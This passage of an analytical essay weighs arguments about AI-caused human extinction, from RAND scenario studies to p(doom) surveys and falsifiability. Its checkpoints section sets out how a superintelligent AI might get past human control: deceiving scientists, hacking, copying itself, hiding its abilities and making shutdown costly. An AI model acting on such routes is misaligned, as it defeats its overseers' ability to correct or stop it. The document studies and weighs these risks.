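An AI that had worked out how to kill everyone would still need somebody or something to carry out the plan. Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, thinks this step makes the scenario implausible. He told CNN that making a dangerous virus would be like building a Lego model without instructions, since one misplaced piece can make the model collapse. If designing biological agents were as easy as people fear, he argued, designing drugs would be easy too. He also pointed out that information about chemical weapons is already public, yet laws, police and control of supply chains have kept the weapons rare.

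Larsen, the AI Futures Project researcher, replied that scientists already ask AI which experiments to run, so he could easily imagine a smarter system tricking one of them into making and releasing something deadly. Soares suggested that an AI might not need to trick anyone if it could use an automated biological laboratory.

Larsen and Xing are partly talking about different stages of the work. Larsen explains how an AI could get somebody to do the work, and deception is a realistic way to do it. Xing doubts that the work would succeed, and better reasoning wouldn't remove the need for trial and error. Each failed attempt would give colleagues, suppliers and the police another chance to notice. Even after a successful attempt, the AI would still have to kill the last survivors.

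Xing's comparison with chemical weapons is less reassuring than it looks. Chemical weapons are rare partly because few people want to make them, and those who try risk prison. An AI would not fear prison and could make many attempts at once. But it would need the same controlled materials as anyone else, so supply controls would still hinder it.

Robots could eventually replace the human helpers an AI would need. Soares told CNN that the danger point would come when robots could build power plants, factories and more robots, and that people might cross it "silently". CNN noted that Elon Musk, whose plans for robots worry Soares, has repeatedly missed his own dates for selling his Optimus robot to consumers. These delays suggest that self-sustaining robot factories are not imminent, but they are weak evidence of what robots will be able to do in 2036.

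Soares regards such details as secondary. He worries about an AI that could "start from almost nothing" and build its own nuclear weapons, or something more advanced, rather than one that takes the weapons people have now. He is partly right, because you can predict that Stockfish will beat you at chess without predicting its moves. But Stockfish starts each game with as many pieces as you have, and it would lose to most club players if it had only its king. An AI's chances would depend heavily on the money, machines and human helpers it had at the start. Assuming that it could succeed from "almost nothing" is much bolder than assuming only that it is superintelligent.

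### Taking control first

An AI might not have to fight everyone at once. In reply to the RAND study, the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that campaigns on these dangers, argued that conquerors rarely kill all the people they want to rule. In May 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the Netherlands' 9 million inhabitants, and the country surrendered. The Observatory argues that an AI that took control in a similar way could kill everyone later, by any method, with billions of years to do it. On this view, whether people can lose control matters much more than how hard it would be to kill everyone quickly.

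The example of Rotterdam makes taking control look easier than it would be for an AI. A German army was already in the Netherlands, and Germany had enough soldiers and police to occupy the country for five years. An AI would need robots or human collaborators to do the same work. Germany lost the Netherlands in 1945 because it had powerful enemies elsewhere. An AI would have unlimited time only if no one could overthrow it, including the makers of rival AI systems.

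Still, the Observatory has found a real gap in the study. The RAND researchers assumed that people would be free to resist and asked whether each weapon could kill them all, so they could hardly have found a scenario in which people lose control first and die later. An AI already in charge wouldn't have to hide. It could make people maintain its machines until it had replacements, and it could spend decades looking for isolated communities. It might not need a weapon if it controlled the food supply.

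The claim that an AI must aim at extinction is also weaker if people have already lost control. Vermeer writes that none of his scenarios could happen by accident, which is convincing if the AI must act in secret while people are watching for threats. Soares fears that an AI could kill people without intending to as it builds ever more computers. That would take industry on a planetary scale, which people would be unlikely to allow if they could still prevent it. So Vermeer may be right that an AI would have to intend extinction while people were still in control, and Soares may be right that it could cause extinction unintentionally after they had lost it.

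Researchers could adapt RAND's method to study this route by assuming that an AI already controls certain systems, then asking what would still protect people and for how long. The Observatory did not do this. It argued that an AI in control could kill everyone if it wanted to, but that doesn't show how an AI would get control or that it would want to kill everyone.

### Checkpoints on the way

If losing control is the decisive step, people might be able to see it coming. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (*Noema*, July 2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues accept for the sake of argument that somebody builds a superintelligence. They point out that it would still depend on people for electricity, raw materials, computer chips and networks. To do without people, it would need an economy in which machines ran the mines, ships, power stations and chip factories. People could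 notice the danger and intervene at each step towards such an economy, or towards giving AI control of weapons of mass destruction.

They add that until this automation was complete, a superintelligence would presumably try to preserve humanity, because it would need people much as people need the plants that produce their oxygen. The comparison supports less than they want it to, because people would be protected only until the AI could replace them, as farmers' horses were until the tractor, and the AI might help to bring about that replacement.

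Richards and his colleagues also deny that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. They note that the spread of plants in the Late Devonian period probably helped to cause a mass extinction that eliminated three-quarters of species, many of them more intelligent than plants. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks superior intelligence is enough to explain extinction. But the plants did their harm by changing the environment, without any hostile plan, which is very close to what Soares fears from AI.

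Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the checkpoints argument formally and assess it. They include simpler versions, such as Pinker's advice about a malevolent "Doomsday Computer", which was "don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, asked whether people wouldn't notice such a threat and turn the computers off. Swoboda and his colleagues distinguish the checkpoints by when they occur:

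| Checkpoint | When people would reach it | Main problem, according to Swoboda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to build a superintelligence | Before it exists | People may not recognise the danger or agree to stop |
| Keeping control of the resources it needs | After | It could earn money, manipulate people or break into systems |
| Stopping short of a fully automated economy | After | The same |
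| Keeping it away from weapons | After | It could gain access by hacking |
| Switching it off | After | It could copy itself, or make a shutdown too costly |

They are right that opportunities to intervene are worth little if the AI can get round them. But they rely heavily on the definition of superintelligence, which covers persuasion and planning, to infer that a superintelligence would probably find a way past each barrier. That inference is reasonable for barriers that depend on software or human judgment, but weaker for physical ones, since even a perfect planner can't hack a machine that has no connection to anything it controls. It would have to persuade somebody to make the connection, and some people would refuse.

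Their doubts about the first checkpoint are harder to answer because they don't depend on what a superintelligence could do. New models have developed abilities that their makers did not predict. Even if experts recognised a danger, companies could lose money by stopping. No leading lab adopted the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 open letter. OpenAI delayed some training after the Hugging Face attack, which shows that a company can stop for a while, but it did so alone and only after something had gone wrong.

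Having many checkpoints helps most if they fail for different reasons. Suppose there are five, and people have a 60% chance of stopping a dangerous AI at each. If the checkpoints are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. If a single cause decides all five, the chance is 40%. Commercial pressure could be such a cause, since it might lead companies to automate factories, ignore warning signs and keep profitable systems running. An AI that could deceive everyone monitoring it could be another. The number of checkpoints is therefore less important than whether people with different interests are responsible for them.

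An AI might also get past the checkpoints by hiding its abilities until it was ready, or by moving too quickly for people to respond. Both are possible, but hard to combine. An AI that attacked quickly would still depend on people to supply power and run chip factories. One that waited for robots to replace them would give people years to discover it, improve their defences or build a rival. Waiting would be much less risky for the AI if people were already building the robots for their own reasons. Each step towards a fully automated economy might then look like a sensible investment, and nobody would treat it as a checkpoint.

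### Stopping an AI that has spread

RAND later ran exercises that began much closer to the Observatory's scenario. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, including Vermeer, 2025) reports on four two-hour sessions in which participants played senior national security advisers to the US president. They first faced a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in the game, they learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents with unknown goals. The agents had spread through computer networks worldwide and controlled some robots, drones, and power and water supplies.

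The participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. This matters for the checkpoints argument because people can notice a disaster without knowing what is causing it. Many participants thought that present capabilities would be inadequate, and that an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible once it had spread so far. They wanted faster ways to analyse AI systems, secure communications, backups for essential services, and a plan for finding and shutting down compromised machines. They also thought the United States had not done the work needed for such a plan.

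This is useful evidence about how prepared the United States was in 2025, but not about how likely the crisis is. RAND wrote the spread of the agents into the scenario, so the participants could not prevent it. The sessions also ended well short of extinction. Still, experienced people found it hard to say how they would regain control, which makes Schmidt's question about turning the computers off look rather complacent. Schmidt had changed his mind by 2023, when he called AI an existential risk, though he was mainly worried about people misusing it.

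*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examined three emergency measures that a government might be able to take quickly and alone: setting off electromagnetic pulses high in the atmosphere to disable electronics, trying to shut down the global internet, and sending specialised AI to fight the rogue system. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), the study found that none of them was reliable and all risked terrible damage. People would lose many of the communications and services they needed to survive the crisis, while the AI might keep running on equipment the measures had missed. Before such a system spreads, its developer can stop it by ending a training run, without cutting off anyone else's power.

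## What are the stated probabilities of extinction worth?

People often use a single probability to sum up their conclusions about whether anyone will build a superintelligence, what it would do and who could stop it. The published figures run from under 1% to over 50%, but many of them are estimates for different events.

In the week of Hubinger's post, Geoffrey Hinton gave a similar estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him telling the BBC that a 10% chance within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", and that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

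In November 2026, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research gave a higher figure and a much nearer date, but for a broader outcome than extinction. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes him as seeing a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year misaligned AI stops people from living normally. They might be dead, enslaved or caught up in a war that AI had started. Wennerberg then imagines believing in a "10-50% chance of human extinction next year", although Shlegeris's figure was not for extinction alone.

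Groups of people have also produced estimates, as have AI systems. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, describes the latest AI Impacts survey of AI researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. The economist Tim Harford reports on the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems make the forecasts.

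| Who, and when | Probability | Event | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | September 2036 | None stated |
| Soares, October 2026 | Over 50% | Extinction | October 2036 | None stated, though he thinks governments could prevent it |
| Hinton, September 2026 | About 10% | AI kills all humans | September 2036 | None stated |
| Amodei, 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None | None stated |
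| Shlegeris, November 2026 | About 20% | Misaligned AI ends normal life | November 2027 | None stated |
| AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey, December 2024 (published September 2026) | Median 10%, mean 18% | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | None stated |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Median 3% | AI causes extinction | 2100 | None stated |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Median 0.38% | AI causes extinction | 2100 | None stated |
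| Automatic AI Risks Outlook, 2026 | Under 0.5%; under 5% | AI kills roughly a billion people | 2030; 2050 | None stated |

The same people can give probabilities that differ several-fold depending on which event they are asked about. The tournament included superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting things like elections and wars. According to The Irish Times, they gave a 2.1% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, but a 0.38% chance that it would kill everyone.

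The condition and the deadline matter as much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of a survey of its regular expert panel in May and June 2026. It asked for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years:

| Median expert's forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progresses slowly up to 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
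| If AI progresses rapidly up to 2030 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The same expert could therefore be quoted as saying 0.08% or 10% without having changed their mind. The panel also thought a much smaller disaster, causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, was more likely than not by 2050.

"Catastrophe" can mean something even milder. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. They judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if nobody made a special effort to address them. But the examples of a catastrophic outcome included a loss of more than $100 billion, so an expert could agree with that judgment without expecting anyone to die.

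Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover, rather than extinction, at roughly even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He hopes they will do better, but thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies.

Véliz, the Oxford philosopher, argues that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". She compares the superforecasters' 0.38% with a figure of 30.5% from nine other forecasters. The comparison exaggerates the disagreement, because the nine were estimating the chance that AI kills most of humanity, not all of it, and over a period a hundred years longer. But she is right that forecasters disagree. When the AI experts and superforecasters in the tournament answered the same question about extinction by 2100, the experts' median was about eight times the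 superforecasters'.

### How AI Impacts surveys researchers

AI Impacts has run its survey four times since 2016. For the latest round, in December 2024, it wrote to 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

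Respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. It may have doubled without a large change of opinion, since people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and the median can jump from one round number to the next when a few people change their answers. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Those high answers raise the mean to 18%, well above the median.

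The 51% comes to about 760 people, fewer than 4% of those AI Impacts invited. Nobody knows what the people who didn't answer think. Researchers who worry about AI may be more likely to answer a survey about its future, which would push the result up. But Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used. If those researchers are as worried as Hubinger and Marks suggest, this would push the result down. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the survey is, and that AI Impacts' own terse description of an earlier round may have contributed.

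The answers also depend on how the questions are worded, which a better response rate wouldn't change. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they gave a 50% chance of this by 2042. It asked others when every occupation could be automated, and they gave a 50% chance by 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should come soon after the first, but it is 56 years later. Wording has had less effect on answers about extinction. In the 2023 round, the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction varied from 38% to 51% depending on the question.

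Even the people who write the questions can misreport what they asked. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that its experts gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. It had asked them what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match to reality. If every expert had been certain that exactly 23% of the panel would say so, the result would have been the same, even though they all expected most of the panel to disagree. The institute corrected the report after the blogger titotal criticised the error, according to a comment under its *Introducing LEAP*.

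These faults don't mean that researchers are secretly unconcerned. Portfolio also mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. That is compatible with the AI Impacts result, because a researcher could think AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction and still worry more about something else.

Interviews with insiders are a much worse guide to what researchers in general believe. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes an interview series that Palisade Research published in 2026. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, and called that absurdly high. Palisade says its sample isn't representative. It approached people through its own contacts, those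 who agreed were mostly people with something to say, and a disproportionate share came from safety teams.

Published figures can also be repeated in what looks like new evidence. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the AI Impacts question to 241 models from 33 developers. The models' figure matches the researchers' median, but Kauk thinks their answers probably reflect their training data, including published polls of experts, so they don't add 241 independent opinions. The same doubt applies to the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, though its low figures show that AI forecasters don't simply repeat the most alarming number available.

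### What happened in the tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, was more careful than a survey. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the organisers' summary, it brought together superforecasters and experts on dangers such as nuclear war, disease and AI. They made forecasts, debated them in teams, and could then revise them. The organisers offered money for persuading others.

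Nobody could be rewarded after extinction for having predicted it, so the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. The idea is that if everyone tries hard to find the true answer, each participant's honest forecast is also their best guess of the others' forecasts. This has worked in some settings where researchers could compare it with ordinary scoring. It works less well if participants can guess the others' forecasts without thinking about the risk, for instance by looking up the previous median.

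Months of argument changed few minds. The middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less. The results clearly also depend on which groups take part. According to a comment on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, 13 members of Samotsvety, another group of skilled forecasters, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%. A takeover covers more outcomes than extinction, but that probably explains only part of the gap.

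Both groups underestimated AI on the tournament's questions about the near future. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. Both groups had also thought it unlikely that AI would do as well as it did on several standard benchmarks.

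Véliz thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth about extinction, and these results count slightly against that view. The experts had given the Olympiad result about 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters had, but they didn't expect it either. Someone could also be right about how fast AI improves and wrong about whether it will kill people. Across the near-term questions as a whole, the Forecasting Research Institute found no clear relation between participants' accuracy and the risk of extinction they had given.

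The Forecasting Research Institute also tried to find out why the two sides disagreed. Its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a study from April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. By the end, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would bring their estimates closer together. One of the best they found was expected to narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about one.

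The two groups agreed far more about the distant future. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) calls the sceptics' long-term concern one of the study's most thought-provoking findings. The groups therefore disagree partly about speed. The sceptics mostly expect change this century to be slow enough for people to adapt. The evidence that AI research is accelerating bears directly on that expectation, and nearly all of it is newer than the study.

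### Carlsmith's six steps

Few of the people in the first table have shown how they reached their figure. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, did so in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimated the chance that power-seeking AI systems would permanently disempower nearly all of humanity by 2070, and that this would be an existential catastrophe. He broke this scenario into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

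| Step | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers can build, at an affordable cost, AI that makes plans, understands its situation and outperforms people at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
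| 4. Some systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Raising the two 40% estimates to 57% would be enough to double the result.

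The main weakness of multiplying the probabilities of each step is that the result is so sensitive to the estimates. Six steps at 90% each give 53%, and six at 50% give less than 2%. Most people can't tell from introspection whether they think a claim about the 2050s is 75% or 85% likely, but six steps at 75% give 18%, and six at 85% give 38%.

The steps also aren't independent, so Carlsmith made each probability conditional on the earlier steps, which makes it correct to multiply them. Conditional probabilities like these are hard to estimate, though. To estimate step 5, you have to imagine a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage while pursuing power. In that world, alignment has turned out to be hard and companies have released dangerous systems anyway, which is a reason to be more pessimistic about whether people can contain them. But a disaster on that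 scale might also frighten governments into acting. Readers who estimate each step as things look today, and then multiply, leave out both effects.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose you think the right probability for each of six steps is equally likely to be 90% or 10%. If the six uncertainties are independent, each step has a 50% probability, and the probability of all six is 1.6%. Now suppose that one underlying fact, such as how hard alignment is, determines whether all six steps are at 90% or all are at 10%. The probability of all six is then 53% in the first case and almost zero in the second. The average is about 27%, which is 17 times the earlier figure, even though each step still has a 50% probability.

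Yudkowsky objects to what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which a person makes almost anything look improbable by dividing it into many stages and being reluctant to give any of them a probability close to 100%. His objection is fair, but the remedy is to estimate the stages better. A person who refuses to divide the argument at all can give a confident total that hides a weak step. Carlsmith's list also covers only one route. The risks from a dictator using obedient AI, or from the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, would have to be added to his 5%.

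Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, raises a different problem with multiplying uncertain steps. He calculates a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but he mainly argues that averages mislead when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. The average in the unlinked version of the invented example also happens to be 1.6%, but the typical case has three steps at 90% and three at 10%, which gives only 0.07%. More than half of the average comes from the one case in 64 where all six steps are at 90%.

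So Bates is right that the average risk could be worrying even if we probably live in a fairly safe world. But people deciding on precautions usually need the average. For example, homeowners buy fire insurance because a few houses burn down, even though most never do.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

The fullest case against using such numbers in policy is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published in 2024 on their website, AI as Normal Technology. They object to governments restricting what people may do because of a probability that nobody can justify to those people, but not to forecasting in general or to private people making guesses. They write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, you would ask for evidence, and that you should ask for it about AI risk too. In their view, a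 forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and none of them works for extinction from AI.

One way to estimate a probability is to use past cases. An insurer estimates your chance of a car accident from the accidents of similar drivers, who are the reference class. For extinction caused by AI, people have suggested extinct animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. None of these helps much in estimating whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Counting the deaths AI has already caused doesn't help either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal notes that there are too few of them to establish a trend, and that any trend would describe present AI, not the future systems people fear.

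Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no event has a perfect reference class. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who identified superforecasters, pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro looked unique in 2015 but also belonged to the class of countries leaving international agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that extinction caused by AI is much further from any precedent than a Greek exit was.

The second way is to deduce the probability from a theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts, they know how the frequency of impacts falls as size rises, and they can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. So they can calculate the risk from an asteroid larger than any they have seen hit the Earth. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress or of how governments behave.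 Carlsmith's calculation resembles a deduction because it multiplies six probabilities, but those probabilities are his own judgments and aren't derived from a theory.

That leaves subjective probability, meaning the forecaster's own judgment. People reasonably trust an unexplained judgment from someone who has often been right. But a good record at predicting elections shows little about skill at predicting extinction, and a record of predicting ordinary events can't show whether someone exaggerates rare dangers.

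Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, predicting events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always gives the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. But they differ on only about one event in a hundred, and then by less than one percentage point, so their scores are nearly the same. It would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart with one standard scoring rule, and around a trillion with another.

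They also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who think AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, people who fear extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it, and in some circles a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment. In 2026 AI as Normal Technology republished the essay with a preface saying that the new estimates are no more rigorous than the old ones, but that forecasters don't intend to mislead anyone.

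Most of this is right. The argument about track records is especially strong, and it undermines any policy that would be sensible at a risk of 3% but foolish at 0.38%. The suspicion that the estimates are exaggerated is less well supported. Narayanan and Kapoor mention in a footnote that forecasters might also underestimate the risk for some reasons, but they leave those reasons out because they think the burden of proof is on people who want restrictions. That is a political principle, and it can't show whether the estimates are too high or too low. On the tournament's near-term questions about AI, the forecasters expected too little progress.

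They also argue that scoring rules reward forecasters for choosing the high end of their range, since assigning a probability of zero to something that then happens can bring an infinite penalty. They concede in another footnote that the best answer is the average of the range. As the invented example shows, that average can be far above the typical case without anybody exaggerating.

A reader commenting under the essay points out that an asteroid has a natural baseline, because astronomers can calculate the risk if nobody acts. If nobody does anything about AI, it doesn't get built and poses no risk. A p(doom) therefore has to assume some mixture of building and precaution, and the people who state one rarely say what they have assumed.

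### Starting a conversation or avoiding one

In a September 2026 column for the *Financial Times*, Harford asked whether "the ritual exchange of P(doom) estimates" is a good way to start serious conversations about AI or a good way to avoid them. He noted that people make predictions for many reasons besides wanting to be right, such as wanting attention, a reputation or just something to talk about.

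He also thinks that an accurate number can be useless. He retells a story about planners at a large mainframe maker who had carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Their total might have been correct, but they hadn't considered that laptops and games consoles would supply some of it. Similarly, a government that somehow learned that the true risk from AI was 10% still wouldn't know whether to worry about laboratories, power grids or its own army.

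Josh Marshall makes a ruder version of this complaint in Talking Points Memo. He compares AI researchers exchanging percentages to students arguing late at night, and says the researchers have no framework for assigning such probabilities. He would rather people discussed something they can picture, such as a rogue AI that takes over the electrical grid of the Pacific Northwest and locks everyone out.

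The answer to Harford's question depends on the number. Hubinger's figure started a conversation, but much of it was about the figure itself, and his post gave no reasons for readers to examine. Carlsmith's 5% is no more reliable but much more useful, because someone who disagrees can point to the step they reject. Two people who both say 5% may also find, by comparing steps instead of totals, that one doubts superintelligence is possible and the other doubts it would be hostile. They would then want different evidence and probably different policies.

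### When nobody knows the probability

Even if the numbers are this poor, one argument for using them is that people who decline to state a probability still have to act as if they had one. Suppose a safety measure would halve the risk of extinction, and would cost as much as the world would willingly spend to save a million lives. With 8.3 billion people alive, the measure is worth its cost if the risk is above about 0.024%. Someone who accepts these assumptions but rejects the measure is acting as if the risk were lower than that.

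This reply is correct, but it proves less than its supporters tend to think, because a decision shows only whether someone puts the risk above or below some threshold. People may also reject a measure because they doubt it would halve the risk, and that estimate is at least as uncertain as the risk itself. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that calculations of this kind lead directly to extreme policies, since with billions of lives at stake even a 1% risk can seem to justify stopping AI development. They compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that you should believe in God because even a tiny chance of an eternity in hell outweighs everything else. The comparison fits people who would act on any probability above zero, but not those who think the risk is 10%, which is higher than many risks people routinely insure against.

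In 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody can foresee the results of a radical technology, just as nobody could foresee what the printing press would do. He called existential risk from AI a "distant possibility", like every other future one might imagine, and concluded that people should go ahead with the technology. Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He describes the fallacy as reasoning that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine.

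Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would know what it was going to do, and that wouldn't reassure anyone. The chance that the aliens wanted to kill everyone wouldn't be 1% just because that was one of a hundred goals they might have, since those goals aren't equally likely.

Past cases don't settle the matter either. None of the hundred or so major inventions since farming has killed humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. But Alexander counts about a dozen times when a more intelligent human species arose from an earlier one, and says the earlier one died out each time, which suggests a risk near 100%. People on LessWrong call this "reference class tennis". Narayanan and Kapoor could use the same example, since they also think that choosing which past cases to compare AI with is mostly intuition. They conclude that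 nobody should rely on the resulting estimate, while Alexander concludes that people have to make their best guess by other means, and his own in 2023 was 33%.

Alexander goes too far when he says that you should give a statement a probability of 50% if you are totally uncertain about it. If you were totally uncertain about what the aliens will do, you would have to give 50% to each of three outcomes: they kill everyone, only some people, or nobody. Only one of these can happen, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. Alexander finds the same problem with dividing up possibilities in Cowen's argument. Ignorance doesn't justify a high probability or a low one, so someone who says 50% needs reasons as much as someone who says 0.1%.

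Narayanan and Kapoor mostly avoid the fallacy. They say the risk is unknown, not that it is low, and they favour policies that would help across a range of possible risks. But they also write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. Another reader of their essay asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. The two would need to describe how restrictions could backfire and give evidence that they would, which is also what they ask of people who put the risk of extinction at 10%.

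## Can claims of AI extinction be tested before it is too late?

Most forecasters can find out whether they were right. A meteorologist who predicts a dry day knows by evening whether it rained. But if a forecast of human extinction comes true, nobody will be alive to record it, and some critics think such forecasts therefore fall outside science.

Vermeer, who led the RAND study of extinction, is one of them. The Los Angeles Times quotes him as saying that people usually portray these predictions as quantitative forecasts by qualified experts, but that they are "better understood as prophecies" because they all rely on "critical untestable assumptions" about how events would lead to extinction. Khlaaf, the former OpenAI safety engineer, made a similar objection in a CNN story that Scripps News carried, saying that scientific claims must be falsifiable "precisely to avoid the nature of religious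 arguments".

The same story compares predictions of extinction with Elon Musk's statement that SpaceX aims to put people on Mars in five to seven years. Anyone can check whether the company has a working vehicle that would go to Mars, or a lander, and it has neither. People who predict extinction give far fewer details to check.

### What falsifiability requires

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. "AI will kill everyone by the end of 2036" is falsifiable because finding anyone alive in 2037 would contradict it. "AI will kill everyone eventually" may be true, but it is unfalsifiable because it sets no deadline. Neither extinction nor survival would contradict a probability such as Hubinger's.

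The opposite claim, that AI will never kill everyone, has a similar problem. It is falsifiable in principle, but the event that refuted it would leave no one alive to notice. People can only observe that they have survived so far, which is weak evidence for the claim. Khlaaf told CNN that you need to be able to "prove or disprove" a scientific claim. Neither side can fully do that for extinction itself in time for the result to be useful.

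Both sides can often propose tests for claims about what would lead up to extinction. SpaceX can't test a Mars landing without going to Mars, but it can test an engine. Similarly, researchers can check whether training gives models aims that developers didn't intend, or whether models resist being switched off. Davila Montenegro makes this point, writing that researchers can investigate mechanisms and test components even though there are no past cases of extinction to count.

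In Vermeer's own study, his team tried to disprove a hypothesis about extinction and found one threat that might disprove it. This suggests that "untestable" is too strong a word for many of the assumptions he has in mind. It does fit a few, such as the assumption that a superintelligence would place no value on human life, because no existing system is close enough to a superintelligence to test this.

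### The case against Yudkowsky and Soares

The most detailed version of the charge comes from Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work with AI, and they begin by noting that their critics think this will destroy the world. They therefore have a stake in the answer. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that training by roughly present methods gives an AI preferences very unlike human ones, and that a powerful enough AI would kill everyone as a side effect of acting on them.
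2. This is a claim about what present methods produce, so there should be signs of it in present models.
3. The book has almost no evidence of this kind. Its main chapter on misalignment relies on an 800-word dialogue between two aliens and a longer story about an invented AI company.
4. The real cases in the book's online supplement fit human motives better than alien ones.
5. When models behave well, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this shows little, because developers train models to seem friendly.
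6. If nothing that present models do could count against the theory, it is "functionally unfalsifiable".

Barnett and his colleagues want to know what the theory predicts about weaker systems. They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask for a hostile superintelligence as proof. They compare suspecting AI of hidden malice to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. This is possible, and you could even say that most possible motives for sharing cookies aren't generous, but without specific evidence of a plot, the idea is implausible.

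They conclude that the book is closer to theology than to science, since it reasons at length about extremely powerful beings that don't exist and ends with a choice between salvation and doom. They would not call belief in a flat Earth theological, because its believers at least start from something they have observed.

### What good behaviour is worth

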